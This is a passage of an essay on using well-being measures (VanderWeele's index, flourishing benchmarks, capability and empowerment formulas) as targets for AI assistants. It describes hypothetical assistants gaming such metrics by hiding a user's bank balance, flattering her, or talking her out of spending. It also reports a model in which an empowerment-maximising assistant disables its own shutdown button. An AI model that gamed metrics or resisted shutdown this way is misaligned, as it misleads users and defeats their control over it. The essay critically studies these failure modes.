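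VanderWeele's Secure Flourish Index, the 12-item profile that VanderWeele and Teubner use, includes all three. VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, then added finances because the rest are hard to sustain without money. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) lists all the items, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

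| Domain | One of its two items |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | "In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel?" |
| Physical and mental health | "How would you rate your overall mental health?" |
| Meaning and purpose | "I understand my purpose in life" |
| Character and virtue | "I am always able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later" |
| Close social relationships | "I am content with my friendships and relationships" |
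| Financial and material stability | "How often do you worry about safety, food, or housing?" |

The index is the plain average of the six domain scores. A ten-item version, the Flourish Index, leaves out finances. Both financial items measure worry rather than money, so a monk who owns nothing and never worries about it would score 10 in the financial domain.

### Whether the parts are separate

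A profile tells us more than an average only if its parts can differ. *An assessment of the construct validity of Ryff's Scales of Psychological Well-Being* (Springer and Hauser, 2006) tested this with data from three large American surveys and found that the six dimensions overlapped heavily. *Bad News Indeed*, a reply by Springer, Hauser and Freese to Ryff's defence of the scales, stressed that the overlap was greatest among personal growth, purpose, self-acceptance and environmental mastery. An earlier working paper, *Survey Measurement of Psychological Well-Being* (2002), reported smaller correlations in telephone interviews, so part of the overlap may come from how people fill in forms.

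Ryff and Singer (2006), in *Best news yet on the six-factor model of well-being*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They argued that the results supported six factors, and that studies of biology, social background and psychological interventions also showed the dimensions to be distinct. Part of this disagreement is about what "distinct" means, because six factors can describe people's answers better than one even when the six are very closely related.

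PERMA has prompted a similar dispute. Goodman and colleagues (2018) found a nearly perfect correlation between PERMA and ordinary subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction and affect. Seligman replied that PERMA's five elements are building blocks of well-being rather than a different kind of it. If that is right, the score for each element may help someone decide what to work on, but the total adds very little to the measures in the earlier sections.

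An assistant could raise one score without raising the other even if the two correlate highly in a survey, as with the five types of well-being that Margolis and colleagues compared. For example, it could strengthen someone's sense of purpose without changing their self-acceptance.

Some of VanderWeele's items overlap much more than others. In an American sample, life satisfaction correlated at 0.75 with happiness, which is in the same domain, and at 0.72 with feeling that one's activities are worthwhile, which is in a different one. It correlated at only 0.29 with always acting to promote good. Sattler, Wilkinson and Lee (2023), in *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*, found that a single factor could summarise the ten-item version. The two character items were only weakly related to that factor, with loadings of 0.32 and 0.30, while the other eight had loadings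 between 0.64 and 0.83.

The profile therefore adds most to a life satisfaction score in the domains of character and money. For character, though, the weak correlations may just mean that the items are poor. The other character item begins "I always act to promote good in all circumstances". An honest person who knows that this isn't quite true of her might answer 6, and so score lower than a complacent person who answers 10.

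Each domain score also depends on only two answers. The usual formula for the reliability of a two-item score is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the items. In the American data, it gives about 0.90 for relationships, but 0.68 for character and 0.66 for health. The health figure is low partly because someone can be physically fit but depressed. Averaging that person's two answers hides the difference between their physical and mental health, which a profile should show.

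### The Global Flourishing Study

Much of the best evidence on VanderWeele's index comes from a survey that VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Global Flourishing Study*. It covers more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, with nationally representative samples, and the researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. The first round took place mainly in 2023. The fourth was under way by August 2026, according to VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*.

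Without the financial items, Indonesia had the highest average in the first round (8.47), followed by Mexico (8.19) and the Philippines (8.11). Japan had the lowest (5.91), then Turkey (6.59) and the United Kingdom (6.88). With finances included, Israel replaces Mexico in second place. The ranking also varies across the other domains. People in richer countries often report higher life evaluations and more financial security, while people in middle-income countries often report more meaning and better relationships.

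The economist David Blanchflower argues that many of the study's variables measure much the same thing, so two or three would show the main patterns. VanderWeele and colleagues strongly disagree. They point out that adults who suffered abuse as children report lower well-being on most measures but do more volunteering, giving and informal helping. Blanchflower could answer that volunteering isn't part of well-being. Whether to count it depends on a prior view of what a good life includes, and that view can't be derived from correlations.

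In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025) used the first round to measure the link between each pair of the 12 items with the other ten held constant. Of the 66 pairs, 51 had a positive link. The strongest was between the two money worries (0.65), but neither worry had a link above 0.07 with any item outside its own domain. Life satisfaction and understanding one's purpose correlated at 0.41 in the raw data but had no link once the other items were held constant. Both were linked to feeling that one's activities are worthwhile.

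Happiness and life satisfaction had the strongest links overall, but those links don't show that an assistant could improve the other domains by raising these two. Zambelli and colleagues suggest that networks could help to identify domains whose improvement would benefit others, but they warn against reading this one causally, because everyone answered all 12 questions at the same time.

The links also varied a lot between countries. The average correlation between items was 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.23 in Kenya. An average score would therefore lose much more information about a typical Kenyan's life than about a typical Hong Konger's, unless people in Hong Kong simply tend to give similar answers to every question.

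The best test of measurement invariance here is a smaller study by Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues, which compared customers of an American financial company with clothing workers in Sri Lanka, Cambodia, China and Mexico, nearly 9,000 people in total. The domains had the same structure in all five countries, and metric invariance also held. Full scalar invariance failed, though by less than it did for life satisfaction (the main index of fit fell by 0.025). The model passed only after the researchers let the starting points vary for the items on meaning, character and health, which make up half the questionnaire. They still call the index culturally universal, which overstates their results.

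The Cambodian workers' health scores were about 1.6 points above the Americans', after weighting for age and gender. But a 60-year-old in Cambodia could expect 10.5 more years of healthy life, compared with 18.1 in the United States. This suggests that people judge their health by different standards, though it doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because national figures for 60-year-olds are a poor guide to the health of young factory workers. Interviews for the Global Flourishing Study also found some differences between countries in how people understood the questions.

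### Adding up the domains

A developer who wants an assistant to maximise a profile has to turn six scores into one number, and the formula affects what the assistant will work on. The baker has five 8s and a 2, so her arithmetic mean is 7.0. Her assistant would raise the mean to 7.33 whether it raised one of the 8s to 10 or the 2 to 4.

The geometric mean multiplies the six scores together and takes the sixth root. It depends on proportional changes, so raising a score from 2 to 4, which doubles it, increases the mean much more than raising a score from 8 to 10, which adds a quarter.

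| The baker's six scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 (now) | 7.00 | 6.35 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 7.33 | 6.59 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.33 | 7.13 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 5, 4 | 6.83 | 6.59 |

In the last row, the assistant has persuaded her to work every weekend, which has raised her finances to 4 and lowered her friendships to 5. The arithmetic mean goes down, but the geometric mean goes up by the same amount as if one of her 8s had become a 10 and nothing else had changed. The geometric mean stops an assistant from ignoring her worst domain, but it also rewards the assistant for sacrificing a lot elsewhere to improve that domain.

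The geometric mean has two further drawbacks. First, people can answer 0. If the baker did so for both financial questions, her geometric mean would be 0 whatever the assistant did for her health or friendships. Second, the lowest score has the most influence, and it is often low partly by chance. Suppose all six of a person's domains are really at 7, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score will then average about 5.7, and the assistant will concentrate on a domain with nothing wrong with it.

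Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they imply that a point of financial security is worth as much as a point of friendship, and many people would disagree.

### The baker's assistant

Suppose the baker's assistant is told to raise her Secure Flourish Index. Getting the shop out of debt would take a year of negotiating with her landlord and suppliers, and the shop might close anyway. Raising her answer to "I understand my purpose in life" is much easier. The assistant could ask her every evening what baking means to her and help her write it down, and within a month her answer might go from 8 to 10. Because the index uses the arithmetic mean, those two points count as much as two points on a financial item, so the assistant has good reason to continue the evening talks and neglect the debt.

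If the developers switched to a geometric mean, the assistant would turn to her finances. But it could raise her financial score by making her worry less, without reducing her debts. For example, it could pay her bills from an overdraft, which would add to her debt, and stop showing her the balance so that she slept better.

Defenders can reply that the six scores can also be read separately. If a user's friendship score falls from 8 to 5 while her finance score rises, the profile records both changes, and she can say whether the trade was worth it. People make such trades deliberately, for instance when they take a well-paid job on an oil rig for a year. The profile therefore has a real advantage over a single life satisfaction score, but only if someone reads the six scores. An assistant that maximises their average has no reason to ask her about the trade.

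Having 12 items also gives less protection than it seems to, because one person answers them all in one sitting and a well-timed survey can raise all the scores together.

Becoming a better person can lower the score on the character items. Suppose the baker realises that she has been underpaying the teenager who works on Saturdays, and puts it right. She is now a fairer employer, but she may feel less sure that she always promotes good and answer 6 instead of 8. An assistant protecting her score would not have brought up the teenager's wages. It would tell her how generous she is, and might not mention that a neighbour needs a weekly lift to hospital, in case she says no and thinks less of herself.

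Faith would be an even more delicate target. VanderWeele's index leaves it out, and Sattler and colleagues observe that religious people value communion with God while others might not. If developers added a question about faith and took a geometric mean, an atheist who honestly answered 0 would score 0 overall. Her assistant could raise her score only by converting her. A believer's assistant would be rewarded for talking him out of his doubts, even good ones.

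### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) adds faith and spirituality to VanderWeele's six domains to make the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions for language models. More than three quarters of the questions have a fixed correct answer, and many of these, such as the anatomy questions in the health domain, come from existing exams. The rest ask for advice. Other language models, each playing an expert in one domain, score the advice with 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable.

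Every domain gets three scores out of 100: one for the share of correct answers, one for the quality of advice on that domain, and one for advice on other domains that also bears on it. For example, a reply about retirement savings that recommends talking to one's family also gets a relationships score. The domain score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores. Hilliard and colleagues chose geometric means so that a model couldn't make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another.

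In the first results, from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 28 models with a total of 72. It scored 88 for finance but only 43 for faith, which combined 74 for correct answers, 43 for advice and 25 for replies on other topics. Without the faith domain, its total would have been 78 under the same rule. A developer who wanted a higher total would therefore do well to start with faith. Doubling the score of 25 for replies on other topics would raise the total from 72 to 74. The developer could try to do this by training the model to mention God more often in replies about subjects such as pensions, which some users would welcome but many would not.

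The decision to include faith is open to question too. Hilliard and colleagues cite research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, linking active church membership with broader flourishing. But VanderWeele treated religious community as a route to flourishing, alongside family, work and education, and not as one of its parts. People of different religions would also disagree about what good spiritual advice is. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) takes one religion's account as its standard. (Gloo, the technology company that directed the work on the benchmark, serves churches, and VanderWeele discloses that Harvard receives revenue from a licence agreement with it.)

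The character scores also vary widely with the type of question. On average, models scored 32 on moral questions with fixed answers and 87 on moral advice. GPT-4o mini, which also served as a judge, got only 6 per cent of the fixed-answer questions right, although guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent. The format of the questions probably caused this low result. Either way, the two scores clearly don't measure the same thing, and it is hard to say which is closer to character.

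### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations of up to six turns instead of single replies. Its 809 metrics come from 26 benchmarks, including Hilliard and colleagues'. Each metric describes a behaviour that helps people, such as encouraging them to reflect on their own reasoning, or one that harms them, such as excessive flattery. A language model wrote three situations for every metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Ten models went through all of them, producing 48,540 conversations. Another model played the user and tried to make the tested model fail. A judge model then decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

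The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7 per cent of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the corresponding figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. In one conversation, a simulated user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh up a job offer in another city. The model first gave a balanced framework for comparing the options, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied "Turn down this offer." The simulated users pushed for failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

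The results support keeping the domains separate. On physical health, for instance, models passed 72.9 per cent of the tests for helpful behaviour but avoided harmful behaviour, such as offering a diagnosis, in only 34.9 per cent. Averaging the two figures would hide that gap. A model's rank also depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna is second of the ten models at avoiding harm if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if every benchmark does.

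Nineteen outside experts reviewed 18 of the 809 metrics. Their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.667 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable, especially as the experts often disagreed with one another. On the four metrics that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44 and 73 per cent of the time. The experts found the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models under test, so the exercise would be worth repeating with a judge from another company.

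Both benchmarks score a model's replies rather than changes in a person's life. One advantage for developers who want something to optimise is that a model can't raise its score by moving a question to a time when the person is likely to be happier, such as Saturday morning, because a simulated user has no schedule and fills in no questionnaire.

But the score can still rise without any benefit to real users. A model that ends every reply by asking what matters most to the user may do well on metrics of agency, but the baker, with bailiffs due on Thursday, needs it to tell her whom to ring. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that passing such a metric doesn't show that users become more autonomous, and in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* the team calls linking the scores to real outcomes an essential next step. Yet they also suggest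 that developers could use failures on autonomy, learning and dependence in training, which would mean optimising for the scores before anyone had established that link. Researchers could check the link first with a trial like Kirk and colleagues', randomly assigning people to a model that does well on ImpactBench or to one that does badly, and comparing their lives some months later.

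## The case for capabilities and real options

A monk who has taken a vow of poverty and a labourer who has never had any money could give the same answers to all 12 questions in VanderWeele's index. Both might have good friends and worry about nothing. But the monk could leave the monastery and find a job, while the labourer has no other life open to him. The economist Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach in the 1980s, compared a person who fasts with a person who starves, who eats just as little but can't choose to eat more.

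Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The capability approach*, define capabilities as what people can do and be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. Functionings are capabilities that people have realised. On this approach, the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance, and we should understand well-being in terms of capabilities and functionings.

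Like life satisfaction, capability is an attractive target because it lets the user choose how to live. An assistant could make sure that someone who likes solitude has people to ring, and let him decide whether to ring them. Many capabilities are also facts that someone else can check. Whether a woman without a car can get to hospital depends on the buses, not on when she is asked.

### The widows of Singur

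Sen argues against relying on people's feelings and wishes mainly because both adapt to deprivation. His best-known example is a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, who generally had less food and care.

If satisfaction were the measure of well-being, an official with medicine to hand out should have given it to the men. Sen thought that conclusion absurd. People who can't change their circumstances often stop wanting what they can't have, because constant longing would be hard to bear. Their contentment is then a result of the deprivation, so it can't show that the deprivation does them no harm. Measuring well-being by fulfilled desires has the same problem, since a widow who has stopped hoping for good health has no unfulfilled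 desire for it.

Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum's *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme showed them that other people lived differently. Poverty had lowered their expectations over a lifetime, whereas the engineer's assistant could lower his in a few months.

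Critics object that the argument lets outsiders overrule anyone who seems too contented. If a woman says she is happy at home with her children, a philosopher can reply that she has adapted, and nothing she says will count against that. Serene Khader has pointed out that Nussbaum relies on striking examples and gives no clear account of which preferences are adaptive. An assistant that applied the idea loosely could treat every satisfied user as a victim. Alison Jaggar also criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes. A company that decided which of a user's wishes were genuine would have much more power than the user.

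Defenders reply that the approach requires people to have options, not to use them. The woman at home should be able to take a job, but she may turn it down. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to decide which options matter. Nussbaum prefers one list for all contexts, while Sen would choose capabilities to suit each context. If people choose for themselves, adaptation can distort the choice again, because a widow of Singur might leave health off her list. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* similarly argues that the capability approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account and then faces the same problem.

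### Asking people what they can do

The ICECAP-A questionnaire measures capability in adults, mainly so that health economists can judge whether treatments are worth their cost. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* describes how researchers in Britain developed it. They interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives and identified five attributes, then interviewed 18 more to settle the wording.

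| Attribute | What the person is able to have or be |
|---|---|
| Stability | Settled and secure |
| Attachment | Love, friendship and support |
| Autonomy | Independent |
| Achievement | Able to achieve and progress |
| Enjoyment | Enjoyment and pleasure |

Each attribute has one question with four answers, phrased as "I am able to" or "I can have". To combine the answers, researchers show members of the public descriptions of lives and ask them to pick the best and worst feature of each. They use these choices to give every answer a weight, and the weights add up to a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). Because the weights reflect the public's priorities, a user who doesn't care about progress at work still loses points for lacking it.

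ICECAP-O, a related questionnaire for older people, replaces stability with security and achievement with having a role. *Measuring capability wellbeing in adults at different stages of life* notes that ICECAP-O's developers did their own interviews with older people. The two separate sets of interviews produced similar lists, which is modest evidence of construct validity, at least for Britain.

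ICECAP-A measures more than health. *Adaptation and assessments of the Chinese version of the ICECAP-A measurement* found a correlation of only 0.45 with the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, close to the 0.49 in an earlier study. Its internal consistency is also reasonably good, at 0.86 among Chinese parents in *Capability well-being in mothers and fathers of autistic children*.

*Happy with Your Capabilities?* replaced the public's weights for the capability measure with new ones, based on how closely each answer tracked scores on the Cantril ladder and Diener's five statements. Attachment and autonomy received much smaller weights, and the average score fell from 0.748 to 0.656, nearly half a standard deviation, although nobody's answers had changed. The weights alone can't show why those two shrank. People may overestimate how much love and independence contribute to a satisfying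 life. Or, as Sen would argue, people who lack them may lower their expectations, so satisfaction scores understate the loss.

The weights may not suit other countries either. Chinese studies have used British weights because no Chinese ones existed. The Chinese version replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness", according to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, so researchers have applied the value that British people put on love and friendship to Chinese answers about kindness. In 2019, Hungarian researchers ran a survey to obtain national weights, with a target of 1,000 adults. *German tariffs for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM)* argues that Germany needs its own weights for a related questionnaire on the end of life.

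ICECAP-A has a more basic problem. It also relies on people's own opinions, so low expectations may improve their answers about opportunities just as they did the widows' answers about health. A widow who has never imagined travelling alone might say that she is completely independent. *Assessing the reliability and validity of the ICECAP-A instrument* also warns that different groups may understand the same answer option differently. The bus timetable is harder to misjudge, but there is no similar record of people's opportunities for friendship.

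### Empowerment in bits

Machine-learning researchers have a similar idea that doesn't involve questionnaires. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the greatest influence its actions could have on its future:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present situation, A is what the agent does next and S′ is the situation some time later. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the future. The maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing actions. Someone who can open any of eight doors has 3 bits of empowerment if each door leads to a different room, because 2³ = 8, and 0 bits if they all lead to the same room.

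An assistant can try to maximise a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) proposed a quick way to approximate empowerment and tested it with real users on a simulated remote-control task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) switched to *effective* empowerment, which is based on how a person actually behaves instead of the most influential way they could behave. It tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated human cook averaged 91 points with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims and 5 with one that used the older *AvE* method.

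In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing lines anyone could predict, so the assistant should write those and then stop. To train it, they used a language model to find the longest stretch of upcoming text in existing programs that was still predictable enough. The assistant learned to suggest that stretch and leave the next decision to the programmer.

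Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, against 6.2 per cent. With simulated programmers, training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but weak evidence about empowerment over a life, because the method estimates only a rough upper limit on the influence of the next piece of text.

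Other people can lose influence when an assistant empowers its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes on a small grid. In 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's other abilities, training it to empower the user left the bystander with less influence than if it had acted at random. In one layout, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts, most often when they could freeze the bystander. Training on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the affected layouts, but the user then reached fewer goals.

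### Options nobody wants

Suppose a 34-year-old teacher in Cardiff has £20,000 in savings and a partner, and would like a child. Her assistant is instructed to give her as many real options as possible. It could help her get a mortgage or find a job at a school with shorter hours. It could also help her qualify for work visas in thirty countries where she doesn't want to live, which would add many more options for less effort.

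Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer to give a person useless options even when doing so blocks everything she wants. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three turns. One assistant lets her reach one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits of empowerment. Another assistant blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches that do nothing she cares about. She can flip one switch or none on each turn, which makes 8³ = 512 histories and 9 bits, so maximising empowerment favours the useless switches.

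This is consistent with *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which proves that empowerment guarantees a certain level of success on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, which isn't true here because hardly anyone has goals about the positions of seven switches.

One remedy is to count goals instead of possible futures. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen. For every goal a person might have, they estimate C, the chance that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is then

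log₂ of the sum of C² over all possible goals.

They allow other exponents above 1 but argue that 2 is a natural choice. Squaring favours reliable options, so two certain outcomes count for more than four outcomes with a 50% chance each (2 against 1, before taking the logarithm).

The formula also allows for human error. For example, the teacher might be about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants from a menu as any one of the others.

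| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 per cent | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60 per cent | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 13 per cent | 5.6 | −0.2 |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, but power peaks at six or seven options. This is an improvement, and power also deals with the seven switches if nobody lists their positions as goals. But somebody has to write the list of goals. The thirty visas can add as many as thirty goals if each country is listed separately, as in "live in Portugal", but at most one if the list only includes "live abroad". Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit the choice of list.

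### Savings, degrees and children

Even a perfect list would not stop the assistant from hoarding. Suppose the teacher could spend her £20,000 on any one of ten things she would value, such as a year of fertility treatment or six months of unpaid leave with her father. Before she spends it, she has ten attainable goals, or about 3.3 bits. Afterwards she has attained one and cannot afford the other nine, so she has 0 bits. An assistant maximising this measure would therefore always put off spending the money.

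Heitzig and Potham partly answer this. If the assistant refused to release the money, none of the ten goals would be attainable and her power would fall sharply, so it would eventually have to obey her. But the formula measures what she could attain if she tried, so the assistant's score wouldn't fall if it talked her out of trying. It could mention that the boiler is old, interest rates are good and her father seems well at the moment. Qualifications raise the same problem, because a second master's degree would qualify her for jobs she doesn't want and take up her evenings for two years.

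Having a child would lower her score even more. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives this as its main safety worry, noting that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday but that nobody wants assistants to discourage people from having children. A defender of capabilities can say that parenthood is something people have reason to value, and that waiting until 44 may close that option for good. A far-sighted assistant would therefore tell the teacher that time is short. It might then recommend that she freeze her eggs rather than have a baby, because freezing them keeps the option open.

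Counting options also misses the value of commitments, whose purpose is often to close options. A marriage that left both partners as free to leave as before would give neither of them much to rely on. Heitzig and Potham prove a version of this for their assistant, which commits itself to a course of action when it can, because people attain more of their goals when they know what it will do. Similarly, the teacher's promise to her partner lets him turn down a job in Aberdeen and buy a house with her. Her assistant would count what she gave up but not what he gained.

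Sen can fairly reply that none of this follows from his view. He never proposed counting options, and capabilities are opportunities for things people have reason to value. Giving some of them up for a child can be an excellent use of freedom. But then an assistant needs to know how good each option is for this particular teacher, and when she would do better to use one than to keep it. Capability theory leaves those judgements largely to her, so the assistant has good reason to consult her but little basis for choosing a number to maximise.

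ICECAP-A gives the assistant less reason to hoard options, since each question has only four answers and further options add nothing to her score once she has chosen the top one. Its weakness is that the score depends on whether she believes she has the options. The assistant could raise it by reminding her every week that she is free to change careers, without finding out whether any school would let her work part-time.

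### Power that ends with the subscription

After three years, the assistant deals with the teacher's landlord, fills in her tax return and writes to her partner's family in Polish. She can do much more than before, and she might sincerely say she is independent. If the company that runs the assistant closes, she will suddenly lose most of that ability.

Relying on a tool isn't always a weakness, as the example of the accountant with a spreadsheet showed. But a spreadsheet can't affect whether its owner learns to manage without it, whereas an assistant that counts its own help as part of the user's power has a reason to keep itself running. In Heitzig and Potham's model, such an assistant usually leaves a pause button working, but under most settings it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power it gives them. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether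 this is undesirable, but it clearly would be for a teacher trying to cancel her subscription.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant plan as though it might stop working at any time. Suppose it can do all her paperwork, so that she can attain 16 goals while it runs and 2 if it stops. Or it can teach her, so that she can attain 12 while it runs and 8 if it stops. While it runs, doing the paperwork gives her 4 bits and teaching gives her about 3.6. If the assistant averages the bits she would have with and without it, weighted by the chance of each, it chooses teaching when it puts the chance of stopping above about 17 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's formula is more cautious than a simple average, so it would switch at a lower figure. Over a working life, the chance that any product stops working is surely higher than 17 per cent.

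Developers could also test what people can still do without the assistant. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores whether models guide a student towards an answer without giving it away, which is relevant to the loss of skill among the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot. A more direct test would be to switch off the teacher's assistant for a week each year, with her agreement, and see which of her affairs she could still manage. This would fairly measure her own capability as long as the assistant hadn't done that week's tasks in advance.

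## The case for letting the person set the aim and using measures only as checks

If the teacher is the only one who can say whether a child is worth more to her than her savings, her assistant could ask what she wants and help her get it. On this view, people should set their own aims, and nobody should maximise a general measure of flourishing for them. Developers should use life satisfaction, affect and the other measures only to notice when something may be going wrong.

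Suppose a bus driver who has just had a knee replaced wants to walk to the marina and back, play the accordion well enough to join a pub session and, most of all, see his daughter, who stopped speaking to him after his divorce. Trying to reach her will probably make him miserable for months. An assistant that maximised his mood would discourage him from writing to her, while one that worked for his aims would help him with the letter.

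### Values, measures and trees

The philosopher Tiberius defends a value fulfilment theory in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values, provided that they suit her emotions, can be realised together and seem to her to make her life go well. The bus driver values being a father, rather than just wanting to be one, if he is moved to act on it, feels glad or sad about how it goes, and takes it into account when he judges his life. Most values also have standards that don't depend on what the person thinks or feels. If he believes that he and his daughter have made up but she doesn't, that value is unfulfilled, so an assistant can't fulfil it by cheering him up.

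Tiberius says that the best life is the one with the most value fulfilment, but she thinks that people can combine their values in many ways and that fulfilment doesn't come in units small enough to rank every possible life. Several different lives could therefore be roughly equally good for someone. An optimiser that chose one of these over another because it scored 0.2 points higher would be treating it as better when it isn't.

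Choosing a measure is also a problem. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, imagine two measures of well-being that both correlate with money, health and friendships, one more strongly with money and the other more strongly with friendships. They could both pass the usual tests of construct validity, and statistics alone can't show which is better. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations to affect because life evaluations track income and good government more closely, but that assumes a good measure ought to track those things most closely. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to keep measuring well-being, but to use theories of well-being when they validate a measure. A developer who picks one measure as a target for everybody is still deciding how much each person should care about money.

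Measures can still be good enough for narrower purposes. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova points out that clinical researchers regularly justify measures for particular groups, such as British people with Parkinson's disease. A questionnaire for people who have had knee replacements could be a reasonable way to check the bus driver's recovery, but it would be a poor guide to whether he should write to his daughter.

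John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) would apply even to a perfect measure. He wrote that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" but a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* applies this remark to AI and concludes that nobody can optimise a person's flourishing from outside, because directing one's own life is part of flourishing. A hedonist would reject that premise. The argument is also much stronger for aims than for means. Even people who accept the premise can hand over many decisions. The bus driver, for example, loses nothing important if someone else picks his knee exercises.

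### A proposal from researchers at the AI companies

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, makes a similar case. It calls for AI that stays safe and also actively supports flourishing in a "user-authored" way, meaning that users and communities decide what the system should pursue. It warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. A system trained on one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the life it is meant to serve, because good lives can include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering.

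An assistant can let users decide without obeying every passing wish. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has consented to from goals that experts impose. If the bus driver asked his assistant to bring up the letter whenever he had avoided it for a fortnight, it could press him without being paternalistic. Someone else could choose an assistant that only follows instructions.

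The paper isn't entirely consistent, however. Its abstract includes "maximizing human flourishing" in what positive alignment would involve. The paper also suggests using immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as proxies for later well-being, so that developers get faster feedback. Such proxies can mislead. The Turkish students, for example, wrongly thought that the tutoring chatbot had improved their exam results. Using these proxies to compare two versions of an assistant would be risky, and training an assistant on them would be riskier.

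### Scoring a person's own goals

Developers can measure progress without giving everyone the same goals. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced goal attainment scaling in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. A patient and a clinician agree on goals before treatment and describe up to five possible outcomes for each, precisely enough for an outsider to judge which one occurred. The bus driver's scale for his daughter might look like this.

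| Score | Six months from now |
|---|---|
| −2 | She asks him not to write again |
| −1 | She doesn't reply |
| 0 (expected) | She replies at least once |
| +1 | They talk on the phone |
| +2 | They meet |

Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling*, give the formula that combines the goals:

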